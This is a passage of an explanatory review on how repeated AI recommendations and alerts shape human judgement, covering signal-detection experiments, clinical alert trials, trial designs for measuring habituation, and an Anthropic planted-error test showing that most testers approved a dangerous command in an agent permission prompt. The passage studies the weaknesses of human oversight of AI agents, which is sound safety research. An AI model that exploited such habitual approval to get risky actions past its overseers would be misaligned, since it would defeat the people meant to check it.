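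Acceptance can also rise with repeated exposure. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants' reported uptake of its advice increased slightly with each session, and they rated the chatbot as more competent and useful. The researchers randomised the type of personalisation, but everyone had all five conversations, so the rise could reflect the changing daily topics as well as growing familiarity. Because relationship advice seldom has a known right answer, greater uptake could mean either well-founded trust or growing automation bias.

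### Equal accuracy, different errors

Repeated recommendations may alter how people judge evidence without making them noticeably more or less accurate. A forensic analyst searching thousands of files for a suspect has to decide how much evidence is enough to declare a match. In signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, this threshold is the criterion. It is separate from sensitivity, the ability to tell real matches from false ones.

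Suppose the analyst examines 100 files that contain the suspect and 100 that don't. With a moderate criterion for declaring a match, the analyst finds 69 of the real matches and wrongly declares 31 others. If the analyst then lowers the criterion but is no better or worse at reading the evidence, they might find 84 real matches and wrongly declare 50. The number of correct judgements falls only slightly, from 138 to 134 out of 200, but the analyst misses about half as many real matches and makes 19 more false accusations.

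Researchers calculate both quantities from the hit rate *H*, the share of real matches found, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of other files wrongly declared a match. *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve:

sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

In the example, sensitivity is 1 in both cases, but the criterion falls from 0 to −0.5. A negative criterion means the person leans towards saying "yes".

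*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures in an experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in each set of 16 words. They completed ten training trials with feedback and then ten test trials without it. One group worked alone, and another received yes-or-no recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Two more groups also received recommendations, one with explanations and the other with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group had a "hypothesis-driven" design, which let them explore the evidence but gave no recommendation.

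The groups did not differ detectably in accuracy, but they did differ in their criteria. Participants were generally cautious, with an estimated baseline criterion of 1.16. The criterion was lower than that of people working alone by 0.19 among those who received plain recommendations, 0.34 among those who also received explanations, and 0.21 among those who had exploration tools. In the hypothesis-driven group it was only 0.09 lower, which could be chance.

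The criterion fell between the training and test trials for people given plain recommendations or recommendations with explanations. Benk and Miller found no such change in the hypothesis-driven group or among people working alone. Sensitivity improved in every group. Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their criterion did not differ from that of other participants.

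In this experiment, a lower criterion means that participants were more willing to say a theme was present, not that they were more willing to agree with the AI, which could recommend either answer. If the simulated AI found themes more readily than people did, following its recommendations would by itself have lowered participants' criterion. Participants would then have copied the AI's bias, and an AI with the opposite tendency might raise the criterion.

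The evidence for a change over time is also limited, because it compares only two blocks of ten trials, and feedback stopped between them. People working alone also lost feedback but showed no detectable shift, so the loss of feedback alone is an unlikely explanation. A lower criterion is not necessarily worse, because these participants started out very reluctant to say "yes", and a lower criterion would help wherever a missed match is more serious than a false one. Benk and Miller's experiment does show that an organisation could monitor overall accuracy and miss a change in the kinds of mistakes its staff make.

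Participants spent 48.5 seconds on each decision with the hypothesis-driven design and 28.9 seconds with plain recommendations, a large difference for anyone who makes dozens of such decisions a day.

### Planted-error tests

Bad recommendations are often rare, and experts may take a long time to identify them. In a planted-error test, researchers avoid both problems by inserting a recommendation they know to be bad and recording whether the user catches it. The test directly estimates *b*, the share of wrong recommendations that users follow.

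Security researchers used a similar method before AI agents existed. In an online experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, participants saw the same dialog message many times in quick succession before its content changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

After the fifth session, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for alternative uses of a household item and had an AI offer suggestions, some of them deliberately impossible. Participants believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. People who had talked to a personalised chatbot accepted about as many impossible suggestions as those who had not. Everyone took the test once, at the end, so the results can't show whether five days of advice had made people less careful. The researchers could have found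 out by testing a randomly chosen half of the participants before the first session.

Anthropic published a planted-error test of permission prompts in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused.

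Anthropic also ran the same commands past the automated classifier in its "auto mode", a program that blocks actions it judges to be risky. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic's published figures are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier agreed:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

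Human review added little to the classifier in this test. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier had missed, or about 5%. However, the comparison covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so a full comparison would also count how often the classifier and the testers stopped harmless ones.

The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If repeated prompts caused this fall, it would be strong evidence of habitual approval or a related effect. Whether the data show this depends on how the vendor positioned the dangerous prompt. Anthropic writes that it appeared "partway through each session" and does not mention randomisation.

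If the dangerous prompt appeared after half an hour in every session, a careful tester might have seen 20 prompts by then and a hurried one 60. The hurried testers would probably miss more dangerous commands, so refusals would appear to decline with exposure even if nobody's attention had changed. Randomly choosing, before each session, how many prompts the tester would see before the dangerous one would largely solve this. The researchers would still have to account for people who finished before reaching it.

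The published rates also imply that fairly few testers saw the dangerous command late in the session. If refusal rates in the middle of a session were between 5% and 17%, an overall rate of 13.6% means that at most about 28% of testers, or some 300 people, were in the late group. At a 5% refusal rate, that group would have made at most about 15 refusals. The classifier's block rate was the same however long the session had lasted, which suggests at least that the later commands were not harder to recognise as dangerous.

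Each tester faced only one dangerous command, which avo们ids the risk that people who discover one planted error may start looking for others. But the decline is then a comparison between different people, so it doesn't show whether any individual became less careful. Even a decline within individuals could have come from approving by habit, tiring towards the end of the session, or reasoning that after 50 harmless commands the next was probably harmless too. Placing a dangerous command just after a long break would help to separate tiredness from the other two explanations.

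The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not damage anything of their own. Some may have approved it for that reason, and programmers working on their own projects might refuse more often. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too low or too high for ordinary users.

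Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. In March 2026, it had presented auto mode as a safer alternative to switching off permission prompts, and it published the test in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The article gives little information about the method, including the testers' experience, the list of dangerous commands and the number of people tested at each stage. The software developer Simon Willison agreed on his blog the next day that constant requests for approval do not make people behave safely. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim to have protected its agent against malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

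The low overall refusal rate, 13.6%, is more convincing than the decline because it comes from more than a thousand people and doesn't depend on where the dangerous prompt appeared. Only a very large error in the method could mean that the true rate is reassuringly high. The low rate is also consistent with real work, where Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, although most of those prompts are presumably harmless.

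### Stakes, time and responsibility

The experiments on security warnings and AI abstention show that people's responses can change for reasons other than how accurate the recommendations are. It is much harder to use these experiments to estimate how large the change would be in someone's job.

One difficulty is that these experiments were short. The finance experiment lasted about 15 minutes and the word puzzles a median of 35 minutes. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) argue in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that single-session studies are valid proxies for longer ones, because they found the same pattern of habituation across a working week. But a doctor may spend years with the same alert system. Responses may level off after the first steep decline, as they do in animals. Over months, people also learn which alerts matter, discuss them with colleagues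 and change their settings.

The participants also had little to lose, since rejecting good advice about an imaginary retirement account would not cost them any money. Real consequences might make people read more carefully, but the deadlines and interruptions of real work make reading harder. Laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate how carefully people read at work.

Hardly any participants in these experiments had to answer for their decisions as a doctor might, who may later have to explain overriding a warning to a patient's family or a court. That possibility gives the doctor a reason to read warnings, but also a reason to follow doubtful ones for self-protection. The app-store study came closest, because the students believed they were risking their own phones and the researchers had warned them that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.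 By the end of the third week, students who saw the unchanging warning were still installing nearly half of the apps they had agreed to refuse.

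## Randomised trials at work

Workplace trials avoid some of these problems because the doctors who take part treat real patients, answer for their decisions and may use the same system for months. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, looked for alert fatigue in a 36-week trial. The alerts appeared in patients' electronic health records and prompted doctors to consider referring the patient to a clinical trial that needed volunteers.

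The 178 doctors who received the alerts responded to about 50% of them at first and 35% at the end. Embi and Leonard's abstract reports a decline of 2.7% per "time period". Later accounts differ on whether a period was one week or two. Two news reports on the paper, Health Data Management's *Study* and Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, give two weeks.

The arithmetic supports two-week periods. Embi and Leonard used a Poisson regression, which estimates proportional changes, so a 2.7% fall makes each period's rate 97.3% of the one before. Starting from 50%, 17 such steps (one for each two-week period after the first) lead to about 31%, close to the reported figure. Weekly steps would lead to about 19%. The 2.7% can't mean percentage points, because the rate would then have fallen to about 4% even with two-week periods.

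Referrals fell much further than responses. According to Health Data Management, the referral rate dropped from about 33% to 9%. If both rates are shares of the alerts shown, about two-thirds of responses led to a referral at the start and about a quarter at the end. Doctors may have begun to answer the alerts with a quick refusal. They may also have referred their most suitable patients early, leaving fewer good candidates for the later alerts, which would justify some of the decline.

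The doctors also saw few of these alerts. Fierce Healthcare reports a total of 907, an average of about five per doctor, or one every seven weeks. The doctors seem unlikely to have become desensitised to such a rare alert, since responses to a repeated stimulus tend to recover during a pause. However, some doctors may have received far more than five, and all of them presumably saw other kinds of alert in between. The small total also makes the final rates imprecise. With an average of 50 alerts per two-week period, a response rate of 35% is about 18 responses, and a referral rate of 9% is four or five.

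The trial's randomisation can't establish that increased exposure caused the response rate to fall, although PSNet's summary of the study attributes the fall to it. The trial randomly assigned doctors to receive alerts or not, and those without alerts had nothing to respond to. The downward trend therefore comes only from the group with alerts and has no randomised comparison, like trends in ordinary hospital records. If some doctors had received their first alert in week 35, Embi and Leonard could have compared them with doctors who had been receiving alerts since week 1.

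*EHR-based Clinical Trial Alert Effects on Recruitment to a Neurology Trial* (2013) reports the first four months of a randomised trial of alerts that prompt doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial. Doctors with alerts made 35 referrals, and doctors without them made none. If doctors hardly ever refer patients unprompted, an alert that leads to a referral 9% of the time may still be useful. Embi and Leonard nevertheless suggested that such alerts may eventually stop being worth even a minimal disruption. They proposed using alerts for shorter periods in community clinics because responses fell faster among community doctors than among university doctors, although the evidence for that difference was weak (*p* = 0.0489).

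### Four effects of repeated assistance

Few trials include a comparison with newcomers. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, of people making decisions with and without help from an algorithm. Every trial gave at least some participants help more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect of that help changed with exposure or lingered after the help ended. An AI tool read the papers first, and one of the two researchers then corrected its answer to this question 36 times, so another reviewer might reach a slightly different count.

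Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring four effects. All four compare people at the same moment, and the people differ only in whether they have help now and whether they had it before. Suppose that a hospital has used a diagnostic tool for six months and measures the accuracy of four randomly chosen groups of doctors on the same day:

| | No help today | Help today |
|---|---|---|
| **Never had help before** | 70% | 80% |
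| **Always had help before** | 66% | 76% |

Write *Y*(past, now) for a group's average accuracy, with 1 for help and 0 for no help. *Y*(0, 1), for example, is the accuracy of doctors who are using the tool for the first time. The four effects are:

| Effect | Question | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | How much better are decisions with constant help than with none? | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | 76 − 70 = +6 |
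| Immediate (δ) | What does help add the first time someone receives it? | *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation (Δ) | How do long-exposed users of the tool differ from first-time users? | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1) | 76 − 80 = −4 |
| Skilling (λ) | How do long-exposed users manage without help, compared with people who never had it? | *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0) | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The immediate and habituation effects always add up to the global effect:

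τ = δ + Δ

In the example, the tool gives a newcomer a gain of 10 points, but repeated use has reduced that gain by 4. A hospital that measured only the global effect would find a gain of 6 points and might never learn that it had once been larger.

The skilling effect is negative if people lose skills by depending on the tool and positive if they learn something lasting from it. Records from AI outages allow a rough, non-randomised study of this effect. The skilling and habituation effects are equal here only because of the numbers chosen. A tool could make doctors careless about its advice without harming their unaided work, or the reverse.

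Suppose the hospital instead switched the tool off for a day and watched its regular users. Their accuracy would fall from 76% to 66%, but 4 of those 10 points would be a loss of skill that the tool had caused. The tool is worth only 6 points compared with never having introduced it, so managers who relied on this test could overestimate its value.

The four effects can all change over time. At the very start nobody has been exposed, so the habituation effect is zero and the global effect equals the immediate one. By a later time *t*, the global effect has changed by:

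τ<sub>*t*</sub> − τ<sub>1</sub> = (δ<sub>*t*</sub> − δ<sub>1</sub>) + Δ<sub>*t*</sub>

The part in brackets is the change that a newcomer would also experience, for instance because the patients are different or beds are short. The last term is the change due to exposure. The same reasoning applies to the response rates in Embi and Leonard's trial. Exposure would explain none of the fall from 50% if doctors who received their first alert in week 35 had responded to only 35% of alerts, and all of it if they had responded to 50%.

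### Why randomising case by case can mislead

A trial can randomise each case instead of each doctor. The tool then gives its advice on about half of a doctor's patients, and the researchers compare that half with the rest. Each doctor serves as their own comparison, so the trial needs fewer doctors. Of the 274 trials, 52 randomised individual decisions this way. The median number of participants was 27.5 in these trials and 100.5 in those that randomised people.

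The comparison is fair if each decision stands alone. It goes wrong if advice on one patient changes how the doctor treats the next. In the example above, the true global effect is +6 points. A case-by-case trial would go wrong in the following way, assuming that the effects of exposure grow in proportion to the share of earlier cases with help:

1. After a few weeks, every doctor has had help with about half of their earlier cases. The trial no longer contains anyone who has always had help or anyone who has never had it.
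2. Because the doctors have had half the exposure, they show half the habituation effect. Their accuracy on cases with help is 78%, compared with 76% for doctors who always have help.
3. They also show half the skilling effect. Their accuracy on cases without help is 68%, compared with 70% for doctors who have never had help.
4. The researchers subtract 68 from 78 and report that the tool adds 10 points.

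The trial has overstated the benefit by 4 points. Half of this error arises because the doctors are less habituated than constant users would be, and the other half because the tool has already worsened their unaided decisions. If *s* is the share of earlier cases with help, the error is:

reported effect − global effect = −(1 − *s*)Δ − *s*λ

Recruiting more doctors would make the estimate more precise but would not correct its error, and a longer trial would not help either. Wang and Baiocchi calculated the error for three simple models of behaviour, in which users grow more compliant, more dismissive or better at judging the advice. All three models leave out the skilling effect, and in each the error grows as the trial goes on. In a long trial that gives advice in half of all cases, the error approaches half the habituation effect.

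The error can also cause a case-by-case trial to underestimate a tool's benefit. If doctors learn to use the tool well, the habituation effect is positive, but doctors in the trial have had only half the practice.

Assigning some doctors to constant help and others to none solves this problem. In the example, this design would give the correct answer of +6. Of the 274 trials, 132 kept each participant in one condition throughout. But such a trial has no newcomers after its first day, so it can't separate the immediate effect from habituation. It also never takes help away from anyone, so it can't measure the skilling effect.

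### Staggering the start and the end

Wang and Baiocchi's solution is to have people start and stop receiving help at different times, chosen at random. They call this a stepped double wedge design. Hospitals already use an ordinary stepped wedge, in which clinics adopt a new practice one after another until all of them have it. The double version adds groups that begin with help and later lose it. A version with three periods would have six groups, and the last column shows their accuracy in the third period, using the same numbers as before:

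| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Accuracy in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helped | Help | Help | Help | 76% |
| Never helped | None | None | None | 70% |
| Starts in period 2 | None | Help | Help | Not used |
| Starts in period 3 | None | None | Help | 80% |
| Stops in period 2 | Help | None | None | Not used |
| Stops in period 3 | Help | Help | None | 66% |

In the third period, the trial contains all four kinds of doctor needed to calculate the effects. Because doctors were assigned to groups at random, differences in accuracy reflect their histories with the tool and not, say, their seniority. Changes such as a winter rise in patients affect all the groups at once. The second period also contains all four kinds, because doctors due to start in period 3 still count as never helped, and those due to stop in period 3 still count as always helped.

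This design needs a larger trial. With 10 doctors in each group, the hospital needs 60 doctors, but only 20 contribute to the estimate of the global effect in period 3. A simple comparison of constant help with none would use all 60, and its margin of error would be about 40% smaller. Longer trials need more groups, two for every period. Wang and Baiocchi therefore calculated the group sizes that minimise the worst-case error across the four effects.

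They also simulated how large a trial must be before the double wedge estimates the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation does. Case-by-case estimates are biased but vary less by chance, so they can be closer to the truth in a small trial. In the model of growing compliance, the double wedge became more accurate at about 175 participants if full exposure raised agreement with the tool by 20 percentage points, at about 833 for a 10-point rise, and at about 3,678 for a 5-point rise. In the model of growing dismissal, it needed about 5,827 participants even for the strongest fatigue they simulated.

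The median trial in their review had 89 participants, so for most research teams the double wedge would be a poor way to estimate a tool's overall benefit. The stronger reason to use it is that case-by-case trials don't provide a straightforward estimate of the immediate, habituation and skilling effects, however many people take part.

In practice, new and experienced users may be hard to separate. Wang and Baiocchi assume that each person makes one decision per period. If a period lasts a week, a doctor in the "first-time" group could see dozens of recommendations and be partly habituated before it ends. A newcomer may also have heard from colleagues that the tool is usually wrong. Researchers can reduce this second problem by randomising whole clinics, but then they need many clinics.

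Users with no experience of automated recommendations may also be hard to find. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an AI tool that reviewed clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a chain of medical centres in Nairobi. Penda had built automated reminders into its records system years earlier, and had introduced an earlier version of the AI tool before the one studied. Clinicians without the new tool might therefore still have had habits learned from the earlier systems.

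### Over-reliance or neglect

A negative habituation effect means that exposure has made decisions worse, but the cause could be either growing over-reliance or growing neglect of the tool's advice. Both could produce the 4-point loss in the example. Suppose that each decision is a simple yes or no, and count the decisions out of 100 that differ from what the doctors would have decided if they had never had the tool:

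| | Decisions changed to match the advice | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time users | 20 | 15 | 5 | 80% |
| Long-exposed users who neglect advice | 12 | 9 | 3 | 76% |
| Long-exposed users who over-rely | 24 | 15 | 9 | 76% |

The doctors who neglect advice miss six corrections that first-time users would have made, while those who over-rely on it make all 15 corrections but accept four more pieces of bad advice. If a hospital responded to the 4-point loss by urging doctors to trust the tool more, it would help the first group and harm the second.

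Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing users to find out whether they are neglecting the tool's advice or over-relying on it. They also describe a calculation that can help, which divides the global effect by the increase in agreement with the tool. In the example, the global effect is 6 points in both cases. The doctors who neglect advice agree with the tool 12 points more often than doctors who never had it, so each changed decision adds half a correct answer on average. The doctors who over-rely agree with it 24 points more often, so each changed decision adds only a quarter of a correct answer on average.

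To do this, the hospital must know how often doctors without help would have agreed with the tool. It can measure this by running the tool on their cases and recording the advice without showing it to anyone. The calculation also assumes that seeing a recommendation never pushes a doctor towards the opposite decision, which might not be true of a doctor who has come to distrust the tool. Recording whether each piece of advice was right would be more direct, because the hospital could then calculate how often doctors accept good and bad advice separately.

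A positive habituation effect can also be misleading. Accuracy can rise simply because users follow more of the advice, whether it is right or wrong, as in Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing compliance.

If a tool makes decisions worse at first but repeated use reverses the harm, Wang and Baiocchi suggest simplifying the interface or giving people realistic practice before they use the tool on actual cases. If a tool's benefit fades, they suggest regular refresher training or showing advice only where it is most likely to help. The finance experiment described earlier also withheld advice on some questions, but it chose those questions at random.

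### Testing the wording and design of alerts

Hospitals can also use randomised trials to choose between versions of an alert. At NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, Austrian and colleagues tested an alert that prompted nurses to order flu vaccinations (*Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, 2021). Nurses accepted the alert only 2% of the time. Interviews suggested that many wrongly believed they needed a doctor's signature, so the team wrote a new version saying they didn't need one.

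For five weeks, the software randomly assigned patients to the old or the new wording. The old version appeared 23.6 times per patient per day and the new one 23.1 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.521). As in other case-by-case trials, a nurse could see the new wording for one patient and the old wording for the next. Nurses who learned from the new version that they could order the vaccine themselves could then do so for every patient, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

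The failure prompted the team to study the alert more closely. They found that nurses who dismissed it did not realise it would reappear the next time they entered information in the patient's chart. This helps explain the 2% acceptance rate, since a nurse might dismiss the alert dozens of times before someone ordered the vaccine. About 91% of patients met the hospital's vaccination standard by discharge.

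The team then removed the "dismiss" button, so nurses had to order the vaccine or give a reason for not ordering it. A nurse who quickly clicked "accept" to clear the alert would automatically place the order. The alert's frequency fell to 8.4 times per patient per day, then to 7.3 after the team added ways to pause it and switched it off in unsuitable units, such as the one where patients recover from anaesthesia.

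The team did not test these later improvements in a randomised trial. It thought the new design was so likely to help that keeping some nurses on the old one would be wrong, so it compared the results with earlier months instead. The drop of about two-thirds is too large to dismiss as a seasonal change, and it spared nurses many interruptions. But the share of patients who met the vaccination standard was 87.7% and then 89.0%, no higher than before. The new button may also have led some nurses who clicked without reading to order a vaccine when they would previously have dismissed the alert.

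Austrian and colleagues tested an alert that reminded doctors to help patients stop smoking. They randomly assigned whole practices to messages that stressed the doctor's extra income, the quality of care or the institution's expectations. They ran three rounds of four to five weeks over eight months and added pictures in some rounds. None of the versions performed significantly better than the others.

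The estimates were too imprecise to show that wording makes no difference. In the first round, for example, the odds of acceptance with the financial message were 0.89 times those with the institutional message, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 1.67. Acceptance rates also differed between practices before the test began, ranging from 21% to 26%. Across all the practices, acceptance fell from 24.3% in the first round to 20.5% in the third, about six months later. Doctors may have been tiring of the alert, but every practice was using some version of it, so the trial had no group of doctors new to the alert for comparison.

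A trial of a few weeks also can't show whether an improvement will last. New wording may attract attention because it is new, and the gain could fade as doctors get used to it. A hospital could check this by introducing the more effective version to different clinics at different times and comparing recent adopters with earlier ones.

Larger trials show that alerts can change what doctors do. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website about research in everyday medical care, describes a trial in more than 60 NYU practices that encouraged doctors to prescribe a recommended drug. Nearly 30% of eligible patients received a new prescription when doctors saw an alert, compared with 15.6% when doctors got a message and 11.7% with usual care. The alerts worked especially well in high-volume settings, contrary to what a simple theory of overload would predict. The website also describes the NUDGE-EHR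 trials, in which pop-up windows suggested that doctors reduce or stop certain medicines. The pop-ups increased such changes by 6.5% to 10.4% over usual care. Both results are averages over the whole trial, so they could hide a decline in how often doctors responded as they saw more alerts.

*Applying the Intention-Action Framework to Specialty Referrals* describes a UCLA Health trial designed to reduce unnecessary referrals to heart, lung and digestive specialists. The trial randomly assigns each physician to one of three groups for six months, which avoids the bias of switching help on and off from case to case. UCLA could also measure habituation by introducing the new decision support to some of the physicians a few months after the others.

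## Hospital records of alert responses

Hospital software logs every alert it shows and what the clinician did next. Researchers can use these logs to study years of ordinary work without running a trial, although they can't choose who sees which alerts. Three studies of these logs appear to have conflicting results on whether clinicians respond less as alerts are repeated.

| | Ancker and colleagues | Cha and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
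|---|---|---|---|
| Place | New York health centres | Seoul hospital | Singapore hospitals |
| Period | January 2010 to June 2013 | July 2016 to December 2017 | March 2017 to December 2018 |
| Clinicians | 112 | 993 | 1,152 |
| Alerts | 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts | 2.7 million drug alerts | 66,049 catheter alerts |
| Overall response | Typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts | 61.9% overridden | 91.2% dismissed |
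| Change with repetition | No consistent decline for new reminders | Overrides began to rise after a year | Responses became more than twice as fast |

### More reminders, lower acceptance

Ancker and colleagues compared reminder acceptance rates across clinicians. The rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. These are relative reductions, so if a clinician who averages three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, a similar clinician with four would accept 14%, and one with five about 10%.

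These results fit cognitive overload, but others in the same study fit it less well. Clinicians who had more patients or more visits in a year accepted reminders at about the same rate as their colleagues. Those who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, though under simple overload they should have accepted fewer. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines they took, explains this.

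The workload result is only weak evidence against overload, because a yearly total mostly reflects how much each doctor worked. A part-time doctor with few patients could still be rushed every afternoon, and the study did not measure time pressure or interruptions.

Low acceptance may also cause repeats. Suppose two doctors each have 100 patients who need a vaccination and who visit three times in a year. A reminder appears at every visit until the doctor orders the vaccine. One doctor orders every vaccine at the first visit, receiving 100 reminders and accepting them all. The other waits until the third visit, receiving 300 reminders, two-thirds of them repeats, and accepting a third. Comparing the doctors' yearly averages would show that more reminders per visit and more repeats go with lower acceptance, even though neither doctor is overloaded.

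*Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* found a similar pattern when comparing individual patient encounters. The alerts it examined encouraged clinicians to reduce or stop medicines. With each additional alert in an encounter, the odds that the clinician would act on the recommendation fell by roughly half. The estimated probability of a clinician acting on these alerts was only 0.69% to begin with. Sicker patients, who tend to trigger more alerts, may account for part of the pattern.

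### Changes over months

Ancker and colleagues tracked acceptance of six new reminders. Only one showed the early peak and decline expected from desensitisation. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for about six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

The exception was a 2012 reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65. Most of these patients still need the vaccine early in the flu season, but later more of them have already had it elsewhere, which gives clinicians a good reason to override the reminder. Acceptance can therefore fall even if clinicians read every reminder as carefully as before.

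Ancker and colleagues thought this seasonal explanation likely but had no direct evidence for it. Records of vaccinations given elsewhere would help test it by showing how many of the overridden reminders were unnecessary. A recovery in acceptance the next autumn would be less useful evidence, because desensitised people also respond more after a break.

The study could also have missed desensitisation to the other five reminders. The health centres had used their electronic records system since 2003, and 126 different reminders were in use at some point during the study. Clinicians may have stopped reading reminders long before these six appeared, in which case acceptance of a new one would show no early peak. The researchers also calculated acceptance by month, which could hide a fall as quick as the one in the app-store experiment described earlier, where much of the decline happened within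 three weeks.

Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, and the typical clinician's acceptance rate rounded to 0.0%. The rate therefore had very little room to fall, which statisticians call a floor effect. For example, a clinician might accept three of the 1,000 drug alerts they receive in a year. If fatigue reduced that number to two, nobody could distinguish the change from chance.

The estimated effect of repeats was slightly larger for drug alerts than for reminders. Acceptance of drug alerts was 16% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. A hospital whose acceptance rate has stayed near zero for years therefore can't conclude that its doctors don't have alert fatigue, because they may have stopped responding before the records began.

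Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts, compared with 0.2% for physicians. After adjustment for patient complexity and other differences, nurse practitioners were still more than four times as likely as physicians to accept an alert. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology. Either way, the physicians' very low rate probably depended on more than the quality of the alerts.

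The Seoul doctors still followed more than a third of their alerts, so their acceptance rate could still fall considerably. Cha and colleagues included only doctors who had prescribed in every month of the study, so staff turnover can't explain the trend. Using piecewise regression, which fits one straight line before a turning point and another after it, they found that a turning point at month 12 best matched the data.

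Override rates were on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12 months. The middle half of doctors had increases of 1.5 to 9.3 points, and the rise appeared in every part of the hospital and at every level of seniority.

Desensitisation alone would normally make responses to alerts fall most steeply at the start, rather than after a year. Cha and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity and fatigue caused the later fall, but the number of alerts in their records also rose after a year, which could be another explanation.

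The override rate can rise even if doctors treat the same alerts as before. Suppose they override 60 of every 100 alerts. If the software adds 14 irrelevant alerts for every 100 and doctors correctly override them all, they override 74 of 114, or about 65%. The hospital's supplier updated its alert rules every month, and Cha and colleagues acknowledge that a significant rule change could have influenced the result. They could check this by repeating the analysis with only the alerts that existed throughout the study.

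The comparison also does not account for season, because it sets July to December 2017 against the preceding 12 months. The same six months of 2016 would have been a fairer baseline.

Doctors who received the most alerts had the largest increases in overrides. After adjustment for specialty, seniority and the variety of drugs prescribed, the increase was 3.29 points greater for the top quarter of doctors by alerts received than for the bottom quarter. The published 95% confidence interval, 3.26 to 3.33, is implausibly narrow for a comparison of two groups of about 250 doctors each. Individual doctors' changes had a standard deviation of 8.3 points, which implies a margin of roughly 1.5 points either way, so the difference is probably still real.

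### Faster dismissals

The Singapore study avoids one weakness of the New York study, because the alert was new to every physician and looked different from the hospital's other alerts. It appeared when a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time and was at risk of infection. Physicians could stop the alert by ordering the catheter's removal or giving a reason for keeping it. If they only dismissed the alert, it returned the next time they opened the patient's record. Each patient triggered an average of 35 alerts.

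Wang and colleagues found that physicians took an average of 5.90 seconds to respond to their first alert and 2.43 seconds to respond to their 60th. The alert included an 18-word sentence about infections, which takes about 4.5 seconds to read at a typical speed of four words a second. On average, physicians therefore had time to read the sentence in the first alert but not in the 60th.

Of the 60,236 dismissals, 14.5% took less than one second and 79.5% took less than three. A dismissal in under a second is good evidence that the physician did not read the alert. In the survey for *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of doctors admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them.

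But the catheter alert always contained the same message, so a physician who had read it that morning only had to recognise it. Some senior clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said responding appropriately took less mental effort than when they were junior.

Comparing response times between patients would help to distinguish expert responses from careless ones. An attentive physician should take longer to answer an alert about a catheter that nobody has reviewed than one about a catheter they had decided to keep an hour earlier. Someone who dismisses alerts automatically would respond equally fast to both.

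The average time may also have fallen partly because different physicians contributed to it at later alerts. Wang and colleagues recorded about 57 alerts per physician, so many physicians never reached a 60th. Acting on an alert stopped it from returning, so physicians who kept dismissing alerts received more of them. If those physicians were also faster from the beginning, the average would fall even if nobody sped up.

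Wang and colleagues' own analysis gives some support to this explanation. They estimated that, across all physicians, responses were about 2.4 seconds faster at the top of a 0-to-1 scale of habit strength than at the bottom. When they compared each physician's responses only with that physician's other responses, the difference was about 1.2 seconds and not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Physicians probably did become faster, but by less than the simple averages suggest.

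### A formula for habit strength

Wang and colleagues calculated habit strength from each physician's past responses, using a formula from research on how habits form:

*H*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *H*<sub>*t*</sub> + α(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> − *H*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *H*<sub>*t*</sub> is the physician's habit strength when alert number *t* appears, and *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the physician dismisses that alert and 0 if the physician acts on it. The learning rate, α, determines how much each response changes habit strength. Habit strength starts at 0 because nobody had seen the alert before.

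Each dismissal moves habit strength a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards 1. After *n* dismissals in a row, it is:

*H* = 1 − (1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup>

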